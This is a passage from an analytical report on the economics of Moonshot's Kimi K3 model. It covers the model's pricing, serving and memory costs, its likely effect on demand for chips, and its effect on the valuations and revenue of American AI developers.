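Bloomberg interpreted the price as a sign that Moonshot believed it could charge more than other Chinese developers because K3 was better. This fits with Moonshot's decision to match the price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 exactly. The Decoder judged Sonnet 5 to be the weaker model, so customers had a reason to choose K3 even at the same price.

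On this view, K3 was bad for American developers' sales but fairly good for their prices, because a company that thinks its product is worth $15 does not want to drive the market price down to $0.87. The Decoder went further and saw K3 as a sign that very cheap Chinese AI was ending, at least for the best models.

#### The cost of running it

K3 may cost more than GLM-5.2 and K2.6 because it takes more computing to run. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, 2.6 times as many as GLM-5.2's 40 billion, and its blended price is also about 2.6 times as high. K3 has 2.8 times as many total parameters as K2.6 and costs 3.3 times as much, based on the $0.70 blended price that Artificial Analysis gives for K2.6.

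DeepSeek's V4 Pro doesn't fit the pattern. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than half as many as K3, yet its output cost one-seventeenth as much. Either DeepSeek was selling at very thin margins, or Moonshot was charging well above its costs.

Estimates of chip costs point towards Moonshot charging well above its costs. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* measures what it costs to run K3 on long agent tasks, using the hourly cost of chips to a hyperscaler that owns them:

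| Speed for each user | Nvidia B300 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| 62 tokens a second | $0.12 | $0.048 |
| 109 tokens a second | $0.17 | $0.093 |
| 156 tokens a second | $0.30 | $0.15 |

The costs are per million tokens of all kinds, so comparing them with the $15 output price would be unfair. They aren't quite comparable with the $2.31 blended price either, because agent tasks probably involve more cached input. But even K3's cheapest tokens, cached input, sell for $0.30 per million at the standard rate. A hyperscaler charging Moonshot's prices would therefore cover the cost of its chips on any mix of tokens, usually several times over.

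Moonshot may have paid much more, because export controls limit what it can buy and it has to pay for staff, research and idle machines. If high costs did explain the price, they would limit any price war, since Moonshot could not cut much further without losing money. The SemiAnalysis figures suggest that a well-equipped American host could charge far less than $2.31 before losing money.

#### Too few processors

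A company that cannot meet demand has little reason to sell cheaply, and Moonshot was short of computing capacity after Kimi K3's launch. Requests in the first 48 hours far exceeded its projections and brought its processors close to their limit, so it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

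The rush cannot have caused K3's price, because Moonshot had already set it by then. But the company had good reason to expect a shortage. In March, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) cited a Chinese report that capacity had tightened after the release of an earlier model, and that some business customers had committed tens of millions of dollars for priority access.

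If a shortage of processors kept the price up, the relief for American developers would be temporary, because Moonshot could cut prices once it had more of them. Releasing the weights was a quicker way around the shortage. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that an open model can run on other companies' computing power.

The main problem with this explanation is that by November some outside hosts were running K3 much faster than Moonshot but still charging the same list price. Nebius produced 228 tokens a second and Amazon 165, compared with 47 on Moonshot's own service. A shortage at Moonshot alone should have mattered much less once customers could buy the same model elsewhere, so either the shortage was general or something else was keeping the price up.

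#### Preparing to sell shares

Moonshot was also preparing to list on the stock market. Shortly after the launch, The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* reported that a funding round might value the company at more than $30 billion. That would be about 100 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (a month's subscription and usage income multiplied by 12), which had reached $300 million in June. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* later reported a valuation of $50 billion in an ongoing round and a plan to raise $3 billion from the listing.

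A valuation like that is easier to defend if customers will pay a high price for the product. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* suggests that K3 gave Moonshot a new "commercialization story" for investors. The listing is therefore a plausible motive for the high price, but there is no direct evidence of this. DeepSeek was also planning a listing, for 2027, but was selling its models for a few cents a task. It had just raised $7.4 billion, so it could afford to wait for profits.

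A company preparing to list its shares would probably avoid a price war in the months beforehand, when it wants its margins to look healthy. After selling the shares, it would have more money to fight one.

Quality and running costs seem to explain most of why K3 costs more than K2.6 and GLM-5.2. The much larger price gap between K3 and DeepSeek seems to reflect a difference in strategy. None of the four explanations suggests that Moonshot launched K3 to start a price war, although a model this good from any developer would put some pressure on Anthropic's prices.

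### Price changes after the launch

Moonshot did not cut K3's price. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026), updated on 27 October, still lists it at $0.30 for cached input, $3 for new input and $15 for output. But on 23 October the company launched a successor, K3.1 Pro, at a third less in every category ($0.20, $2 and $10), which lowers the blended price to $1.54.

Other developers' prices had moved by then as well. These are output prices per million tokens, with the November figures from Solvimon:

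| | July 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 (Fable 5) | $40 (Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI's Sol | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $10 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Moonshot's flagship | $15 (K3) | $10 (K3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 off-peak, $3.96 at peak times |

In July, K3's output cost half as much as Sol's. By November, both companies charged $10. OpenAI had reached that price first with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Willison noted that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro launched at the same price. He also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's more expensive line, at 53. K3.1 Pro was also stronger than K3 and cost less.

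Anthropic also cancelled a planned price increase for Sonnet 5 on 10 August, less than four weeks after K3 came out, and in September it priced Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5. This looks somewhat like the price competition that investors who sold shares had feared. K3 may have contributed, but American developers were also competing with one another, and new models often cost less than the ones they replace.

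Not every price fell. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 for output, more than Sol had cost in July. Google had launched Gemini 4 Carbon at an introductory $10 and planned to double that on 1 December. DeepSeek had raised V4 Pro's output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its July level. Moonshot still charged much more than DeepSeek, but the gap had narrowed. K3's output had cost 17 times as much as V4 Pro's, while K3.1 Pro's cost between 2.5 and 5 times as much.

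Moonshot was also withdrawing its own cheap models, the K2 series, which it closed to new customers on 31 October and planned to retire by the end of December. A customer who moves from K2.6 to K3.1 Pro will pay a blended price of $1.54 instead of $0.70, more than twice as much per token, even though Moonshot's flagship has become cheaper.

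## Whether cheaper open models reduce demand for chips

Cheaper models won't reduce demand for chips if people use enough extra AI to offset the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power had many new uses. This is now called the Jevons paradox. According to Financial News, SemiAnalysis predicted the same effect for AI on 18 July, two days after K3's launch, arguing that K3's efficiency would spread the technology and so raise demand for processors, HBM, ordinary memory and networking equipment.

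Whether the paradox occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes for each 1% change in price.

### A worked example

If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, then

new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^ε

and customers' total spending changes by that ratio times (new price ÷ old price).

Suppose the price of a million output tokens falls from $50 to $15, the July prices of Fable 5 and K3. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers use about 6.1 times as many tokens and spend 1.8 times as much. If it is 0.7, they use 2.3 times as many tokens but spend 30% less. If it is 1, spending doesn't change.

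Few customers saw so large a price cut. K3 cost about 10% less per finished task than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a customer who switched from Sol to K3 would do 16% more tasks if the elasticity of demand were 1.5, and 7% more if it were 0.7. Their spending would rise by 5% in the first case and fall by 3% in the second, and neither change would matter much to Nvidia.

### Thinner margins or less computing

Customers' spending is not the same thing as chip use, which is the number of tokens times the computing per token. A developer can cut its price by accepting a thinner profit margin. Each token then takes as much computing as before, so chip use rises with the number of tokens, whatever the elasticity. If the developer instead cuts the price because it has found a way to use less computing, chip use may fall. For a price cut from $50 to $15, with 1 as the starting level:

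| | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Customers' spending | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Chip use, if the whole cut comes from margins | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Chip use, if the whole cut comes from efficiency | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The Jevons argument depends on an elasticity above one only in the bottom row. Most real price cuts combine the cases in the table. If computing per token halves while the price falls from $50 to $15, chip use rises if the elasticity is above about 0.58, the level at which token use doubles (3.33^0.58 ≈ 2).

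K3 looks much more like the margin case, because it takes more computing per token than the Chinese models it competes with. It uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. Its predecessor uses 32 billion, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A customer who moves from either of those to K3 therefore increases chip use, unless K3 needs far fewer tokens for the same work.

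Investors were worried by K3's comparison with American models, whose computing per token is unknown because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' sizes. K3 would reduce chip use only if Fable 5 needed considerably more computing per token and the lower price led customers to use only a little more. K3's price was also several times the cost of the chips an efficient American host would need, which suggests that competition could lower it a good deal further by reducing margins alone.

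### Whether buyers can pay for the chips

Thinner margins have a cost for chip makers too. Take a developer with $100 of revenue and an 80% gross margin, so that it spends $20 on computing and keeps $80. It cuts its price by 70% without becoming any more efficient:

| | Before | After, elasticity 0.7 | After, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 | $183 |
| Computing | $20 | $46 | $122 |
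| Gross profit | $80 | $23 | $61 |

The developer needs far more computing to serve its customers in both cases, but has less profit left to train its next model. Training also takes chips, so some of the extra demand from customers may only replace lost demand from training. A developer that started with a margin below 70% couldn't make this cut without selling below cost.

Hyperscalers and developers can cover such a gap for a while by borrowing or selling shares, as long as lenders and shareholders are willing, but some were already uneasy about the size of the bill. Rich Privorotsky, a partner at Goldman Sachs, told clients that scaling up the computing used for initial training was no longer the only way to gain a lead. His team added that if companies could develop leading models far more cheaply than in the West, those that had invested the most would run the greatest risk of having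 overinvested, according to Phoenix Finance's *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026). Chip orders can therefore slow even while demand for tokens grows quickly, if those paying for the chips expect to receive too little of the benefit.

### What K3 needs to run

A mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token than a dense model of the same size, but it needs as much memory to hold its parameters. K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, but the next token may need any of the others, so all 2.8 trillion have to stay in fast memory.

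Moonshot AI stores most of the parameters in a four-bit format. The minimum storage is therefore

2.78 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.39 terabytes

The released files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because the format adds a scaling factor for every 32 parameters and Moonshot left some parts, including the attention layers, at higher precision. In the 16-bit format common in training, the parameters would take 5.56 terabytes.

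The smallest practical machine for running K3 is cheaper than some commentary suggested. AMD calculates that the model fits on one server with eight of its MI355X processors, each with 288 gibibytes (GiB) of HBM. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) That leaves about 83 GiB free per processor, though AMD's estimate excludes several kinds of working memory. Dell's Hugging Face page for the model also lists a server with Nvidia's B300 processors as compatible.

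Serving many customers at a good speed, however, calls for Weinbach's $4 million to $6 million racks. A processor has to read an expert's parameters from memory before using them, but one read can serve every token that needs that expert at that moment. With 16 of 896 experts in use, an average expert receives one token in 56. To give each expert 64 tokens at a time, an operator must process about 3,600 tokens at once. That takes many simultaneous users and many processors with very fast links between them, which is why Moonshot recommends systems of 64 or more processors.

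K3 therefore needs a lot of memory for the amount of arithmetic it does, and an operator has to provide nearly all of it before serving the first customer. Tom's Hardware concluded that memory makers would keep making a great deal of money. A company that runs its own copy of K3 has to pay for about 1.5 terabytes of HBM even if its staff ask only a few questions a day. If it rents K3 by the token from a busy host, it shares that memory with thousands of other customers. Open weights therefore raise memory demand more when many companies run their own copies than when a few hosts serve everybody.

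### Memory for long conversations

K3's design does save memory elsewhere, in the KV cache. In ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, the model stores two lists of numbers in this cache for every token: a key, which later tokens can match against, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. The cache therefore grows with every token.

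Three-quarters of K3's attention layers replace the growing cache with a table of fixed size. Each of a layer's 96 attention heads, which work in parallel, keeps a matrix S of 128 × 128 numbers. In the simplest version of this method, called linear attention, the model updates S for each new token with key k and value v, and reads it with a query q:

S ← S + k vᵀ

output = qᵀ S

The matrix S stays the same size however long the text becomes, but old and new information mix together in it. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, deals with this in three steps, which *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* traces through the published code. The model first fades each row of S at its own rate, so some information lasts a whole document and some disappears within a few tokens. It then subtracts what S already returns for the new key, and finally writes the new value in its place.

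A fixed table can't hold every detail of a million tokens. K3 therefore keeps ordinary attention in 24 of its 93 layers, in a compressed form that DeepSeek invented. These layers still need 27 kibibytes (KiB) for each token, compared with 105 KiB if all 93 layers worked this way. The other 69 layers need a fixed 222 mebibytes (MiB) per conversation, or more if the operator stores them at higher precision. From these figures, the memory for one conversation is:

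| Length in tokens | Compressed ordinary attention in all layers | K3's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 GiB | 0.24 GiB |
| 10,000 | 1.0 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
| 100,000 | 10.0 GiB | 2.8 GiB |
| 1,048,576 (the maximum) | 105 GiB | 27 GiB |

The memory saving approaches a factor of 3.9 in very long conversations, but K3 uses more memory below about 2,900 tokens. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, credits the fixed-size tables with making million-token texts practical. Moonshot reports that the method also lets K3 write up to 6.3 times faster when the text is that long, according to SemiAnalysis.

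This efficiency gain could on its own reduce orders for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects more memory demand anyway, partly because the gain doesn't reduce the memory needed to store the 2.8 trillion parameters. Its other engineering reason is that when a user sends a follow-up message, the host wants to resume from stored results rather than process the whole conversation again. An ordinary cache lets it resume from any token, but a fixed-size table holds only the state as of the latest token, so the host has to save copies of the table along the way. vLLM saves one about every 32,000 tokens and another at the end of each prompt, and SemiAnalysis concludes that in practice the memory still grows with the length of the conversation.

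The effect is limited. A conversation of a million tokens needs 32 regular copies, which add about 7 GiB. K3 averaged 83 turns in Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks. If the conversation has that many turns and the host also keeps a copy for each, those add another 18 GiB. The total is then about 52 GiB, half of what the older design would need. Hosts can also move idle copies from HBM to ordinary memory or disks, so this part of the demand would benefit makers of cheaper memory as well as HBM suppliers.

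The engineering therefore doesn't settle the matter in SemiAnalysis's favour, because K3 needs more memory for its parameters than earlier open models but less for each long conversation. Whether total demand rises depends on elasticity, meaning how many more long conversations people hold once they are cheaper. Demand for long conversations may well respond most to lower prices, since programming agents that read a whole codebase were hardly practical when every token of context took four times as much memory.

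### What Moonshot used to train K3

Moonshot has published a detailed account of K3's design but not the figures that would show how much computing it took. It has not disclosed:

- how many processors it used for the main training run, or which type;
- how many tokens it trained K3 on;
- how many hours of processor time the training took.

Moonshot hasn't published a training cost either. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), which points out these gaps, guesses that Moonshot had resources similar to DeepSeek's. That would mean several thousand processors equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, but no large supply of the newer 72-processor racks.

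Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including the advanced Blackwell ones that US rules bar from China. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, citing the same report, adds that Moonshot used the data centres of two Chinese companies. Neither had enough Blackwell chips, so Moonshot had to link eight-processor servers across several sites. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and had also used GB300s in Thailand.

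A rough estimate of the computing is possible if one assumes a number of tokens. Suppose Moonshot used 15.5 trillion, as it did for K2. The usual formula gives

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

which is about three times the figure the same formula gives for DeepSeek's V3. At V3's efficiency and assumed rent, that comes to nearly 8 million H800 hours, or about $16 million. Twice as many tokens would double both figures. They leave out failed runs, experiments and reinforcement learning, so they say little about what K3 cost Moonshot altogether. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, made the same objection to the $4.6 million reported for K2 Thinking, which he called "not an official number". Training costs are hard to quantify because research and experiments make up a large part of them, he explained in Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million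 Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

Moonshot's own behaviour is a small example of the Jevons paradox. Gordon reports that its president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum earlier in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." The company worked on efficiency instead, and K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much from a given amount of computing as K2's. Moonshot could have used that gain to build another K2 with 40% of the computing, but it built a model that does more than three times as much arithmetic per token. Unless it trained K3 on less than a third as much text, the main training run took more computing than K2's. The Information reports that Moonshot is already planning a significantly larger K4 and wants more Blackwell chips for it.

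When better methods make each processor more productive, a developer trying to catch up has more reason to want another one. This weakens the idea that efficient developers stop wanting chips, but it doesn't show how much AI customers will buy at a lower price.

### The suspension of new subscriptions

Most accounts say that Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions 48 hours after K3's launch, when requests were nearing the limit of its processors. A headline listed beside *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) dates the announcement to 10:58 p.m. Beijing time on 19 July, about 68 hours after Arena's post. According to Tom's Hardware, subscriptions still had a waiting list at the end of the month.

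Phoenix Finance thought the episode seemed to confirm the Jevons paradox, because better models attract more use and so worsen the shortage of computing power. The shortage does show that Moonshot, an open developer praised for its efficiency, had more demand than it could serve and still needed many more chips.

It is poor evidence that K3 raised demand across the industry. Some of the new users had presumably switched from another model, which would have freed processors at Z.ai, Anthropic or elsewhere. Others were curious about a famous launch and may have left again. The export controls had also left Moonshot with unusually little spare capacity, so an increase that was modest by American standards could have filled its cluster.

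The shortage is even weaker evidence about price elasticity. Moonshot suspended subscriptions, which cost up to $199 a month, but not its pay-per-token service. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another request until they reach their plan's limits. K3 was also more expensive than the model it replaced, so if anything the rush shows how strongly people respond to quality. Price cuts and quality improvements both increase data-centre use, but only the response to price can test the Jevons argument.

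### Whether the demand reaches Nvidia or Huawei

More demand for computing would not help Nvidia's shareholders if customers met it with Huawei's chips. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend processors supported K3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights. This support means that the software works on those chips, but it doesn't show how many customers run K3 on them or how fast it runs.

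吕 suggests that K3 has moved beyond Nvidia's ecosystem, citing Moonshot's tests, which covered both Nvidia's H200 and another vendor's processors. Those tests measured how well K3 could write fast programs for the chips, so they don't show that anyone was serving K3 on them. Moonshot reportedly serves its own customers with Nvidia's H20, an older processor that Nvidia may sell in China. In a report summarised by Tom's Hardware, a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said that Chinese processors were one or two generations behind Nvidia's and had waiting times of several months.

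Documents that Bloomberg saw in November suggest that Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's best chips. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes an August deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million each. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

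If the documents are right, Moonshot was willing to pay a very large premium to avoid Huawei's processors because it thought them a poor substitute. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. These intermediaries would have kept most of the premium, since Nvidia earned only the original price when it sold the chips.

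K3's open weights allow American and European hosts to run it, and they can legally buy Nvidia's latest processors. Nvidia also offers K3 and lists Blackwell as the supported hardware. AMD is Nvidia's more immediate competitor outside China, since SemiAnalysis's figures show K3 running at about half the cost on AMD's MI355X at several speeds. For now, K3's success outside China probably means more business for both companies. Inside China, it creates demand that Huawei will be well placed to take once it can make enough good processors, especially if the United States enforces its export controls more strictly.

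### What the data on tokens and capex suggest

The best test would be to cut the price of an unchanged model and count how many more tokens customers buy. The available figures are cruder, but they show that spending on chips has kept rising while the computing needed for each token has fallen.

Google said at its developer conference in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. By July the figure was 980 trillion. Alphabet's capital spending rose much more slowly, from about $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025. The cost per token must have fallen steeply for Google to serve fifty times as many on that budget, yet Alphabet still spent more overall.

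Better hardware accounts for some of the fall. In December 2025 Nvidia said that its server with 72 linked processors had improved the performance of Kimi K2 Thinking tenfold over the previous generation, according to ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshot AI and others* (2025). Unlike the saving from a better algorithm, this one requires companies to buy Nvidia's new server.

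Capital spending grew even faster in 2026. Ji and Pedone report that Alphabet planned to spend more than twice its 2025 total, and that Morgan Stanley thought the largest technology companies could together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Anyone who predicted in January 2025 that cheap Chinese models would soon reduce chip orders was wrong about the next eighteen months.

One would expect that pattern with an elasticity above one, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Models improved greatly over the same period, and people would have used them more even at constant prices. Google put AI answers at the top of search results, so many of its tokens went to users who had neither requested nor paid for them. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens per question. If these changes caused most of the growth, customers' response to price alone could have been weak.

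The capex figures are also an imperfect measure of how much computing customers are using. They include buildings, power equipment and chips for training, and they reflect what companies expect to need. Some of the growth also comes from higher memory prices, which increase spending without adding any computing capacity.

Even so, the evidence favours those who expected K3 to increase chip use. K3 takes more computing per token than other Chinese models, and competition from it would probably lower prices mainly by cutting margins, so chip use could rise even with a price elasticity of demand of 0.7. Chip orders would fall only if American models use far more computing than K3 and customers barely respond to price, or if the people financing the data centres lose confidence. The loss of confidence seems more likely, given how sharply Alphabet's shares fell when it raised its capital spending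 plan the week after K3's launch.

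## Whether Kimi K3 could take revenue from other AI developers

Chip makers can sell processors to whoever runs K3, but OpenAI and Anthropic lose revenue when a customer switches to it. Z.ai and MiniMax were even more exposed because their customers had already accepted Chinese models.

### The $314 billion estimate

OpenAI and Anthropic were both unlisted in July, so neither had a share price that could fall. The broker IG offered a substitute, a market in which customers bet on what a company will be worth at the close of its first day of trading. A customer who buys at $1.5 trillion makes money if the company closes that day above that value and loses money if it closes below. The bet's current price is the company's implied value. If the company cancels its listing, IG cancels the bet.

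Tony Sycamore, an analyst at IG, estimated that the two companies had lost a combined $314 billion of implied value after K3's launch, as *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* reported on Monday 20 July. Sycamore (2026), in *Kimi K3 shock*, raised the figure to $392 billion the next day. These are the implied values in trillions of dollars:

| | June peak | Thursday 16 July | Tuesday 21 July | Change after K3 |
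|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.220 | 1.789 | 1.557 | −13% |
| OpenAI | 1.750 | 1.322 | 1.163 | −12% |

Both lost far more than Nvidia, and they were still losing value after chip shares had begun to recover. This fits Baker's view that K3 was bad for the two developers and good for almost everyone else. But here too, the decline had started before K3's launch. The two companies lost about $860 billion of implied value between their June peaks and the day of the launch, more than twice what they lost afterwards.

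The size of the loss is doubtful because IG sets the prices itself and other measures gave very different values. Private sales of existing shares implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI on 10 July, though almost nobody was willing to sell, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Six days later, IG's market valued Anthropic almost $600 billion higher, a gap larger than the combined loss for both companies attributed to K3.

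The direction of the move is easier to believe. *Gain exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI before the IPO*, a report from the data company Allium, found that prices of futures on the two companies' valuations anticipated the terms of later funding rounds, even though only about $100,000 of the futures traded each day.

Anthropic's listing on 19 November provided an ambiguous check. The shares closed at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.75 trillion, nearly what IG's market had implied before K3. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value below even the July low. The higher value implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion, so the lower one probably excludes options and other shares not yet issued.

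OpenAI had raised $11 billion by early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That valuation is about halfway between IG's values before and after K3, and below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI originally sought. *警惕OpenAI，成为AI产业下一个“大雷* (Huxiu, 2026) attributes the reduction mainly to Anthropic's listing, which gave investors a public price to compare with OpenAI's.

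### Customers who had already switched

Some American companies were using Moonshot's models before K3 came out. Gordon reports that the delivery company DoorDash sent "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and that its chief technology officer, Andy Fang, described the result as "better quality, cheaper cost". In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, acknowledged that its Composer 2 agent ran on Kimi K2.5. The American developer Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune.

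These examples show that American companies will use a Chinese model, but they are weak evidence that companies will use K3, whose output costs almost four times as much as K2.6's. A company that moved its simplest work to Kimi to save money has little reason to pay K3's price for that work. Companies would have to choose K3 for harder tasks, which DoorDash was apparently keeping for other models.

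Moonshot also does not necessarily earn money when a customer leaves Anthropic. Willison (2026) points out that, under the K2 licence, the largest commercial products had only to display the name "Kimi K2". Cursor could therefore take a Kimi model, train it further and sell the result under its own name.

In the week of K3's launch, the five most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace all came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. None of the models was Moonshot's.

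OpenRouter's ranking leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude through an app, and companies that buy from a developer directly or through a cloud platform, as large businesses mostly do. The ranking also counts tokens rather than dollars. DeepSeek V4 would have to generate 57 times as many output tokens as Claude Fable 5 to earn the same revenue from them. Chinese developers could therefore lead on OpenRouter while taking very little of the industry's revenue.

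### Reasons for American customers to stay away

Khan, the Morningstar analyst, expected American businesses and government suppliers to avoid Chinese models. That prediction is too strong for businesses in general, since DoorDash and Cursor had already adopted one.

Xie Siyuan, an investor quoted in *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026), thought large companies would usually prefer the most advanced closed models. Xie expected users to move towards mid-range models while profits went to the leaders. If so, K3 could become popular without hurting Anthropic much.

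Quality is another obstacle. Moonshot admitted at launch that K3 was less pleasant to use than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, and Morningstar doubted that K3's scores would carry over to real work. K3's second place in Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks suggests that tuning doesn't explain all of its success. But K3 cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8 in that test, which removes an American company's main reason to switch.

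### The licence and the American clouds

K3's licence lets a company run the model for its own use without paying, but companies with more than $20 million in revenue need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to it. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.

In late August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). At K3's blended price of $2.31 per million tokens, Moonshot would receive $0.69 and the host would keep $1.62. A host that spends $1 on computing would have to charge at least

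$1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ $1.43

to break even. The fee makes it harder for hosts to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would give Moonshot an income from customers that it lacks the processors to serve.

The talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not agreed how to divide the revenue, who could see customers' data or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Amazon was selling K3 by November, so it had presumably reached some agreement. The three clouds' interest suggests that they did not expect every American business to act as Khan predicted, although they also have customers in other countries.

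The US government could also prohibit a contract with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model's weights as a transfer of information, which the government may have no power to stop. But paying Moonshot a share of revenue is plainly a business transaction. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries on security grounds, and sanctions would forbid Americans to do any business with Moonshot.

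### What Washington had done by the autumn

K3's launch revived proposals to ban Chinese models. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays an Axios report that parts of the administration were renewing earlier efforts to ban them. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument in Silicon Valley over such bans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accused the company of copying Fable and acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance.

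By mid-October the administration had neither blacklisted the Chinese developers nor banned their models from commercial use, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering two narrower measures:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that relies on them.
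- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs.

Neither version was law yet. If the Senate's version passed, Cursor probably could not sell Composer 2 to the Pentagon, because it built the agent on Kimi K2.5. Khan's prediction is therefore much stronger for government suppliers than for companies like DoorDash. Suppliers that expect such a law already have reason to avoid K3.

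### American developers' revenue after the launch

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after K3 came out, but more slowly. Fortune reported in November, from a securities filing, that the company had taken $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which began two weeks before the launch. That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by about 144%. Working backwards from those rates gives:

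| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion |

The first two quarters add up to about $16.3 billion, the same as the half-year figure in 吕's article. For comparison, Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

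K3 was too small to explain much of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth, although growth slowed in both dollar and percentage terms, as one would expect if K3 were taking customers. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought Anthropic's quarterly revenue to about $28 billion, $11 billion more than it actually was. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June, or $75 million a quarter.

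Moonshot's president said two days after the launch that recurring revenue from businesses had risen several-fold, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. Suppose K3 increased Moonshot's total revenue fivefold, adding $300 million a quarter, and all of the extra money came from customers who would otherwise have used Fable 5. Fable 5 cost 2.9 times as much per task, so Anthropic would have lost

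$300 million × 2.9 ≈ $0.9 billion

or about 8% of the $11 billion. This calculation leaves out K3's sales through other hosts. It also leaves out what Anthropic lost by keeping its own prices down, for instance when it cancelled the price increase for Sonnet 5 in August. On the other hand, it generously assumes that every new Moonshot customer came from Anthropic's most expensive model.

Revenue growth that fast, more than doubling in a quarter, was bound to slow eventually, even without K3. Anthropic also reported an operating loss for the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It would be unlikely to have rented extra processors at high prices if it had been running out of customers.

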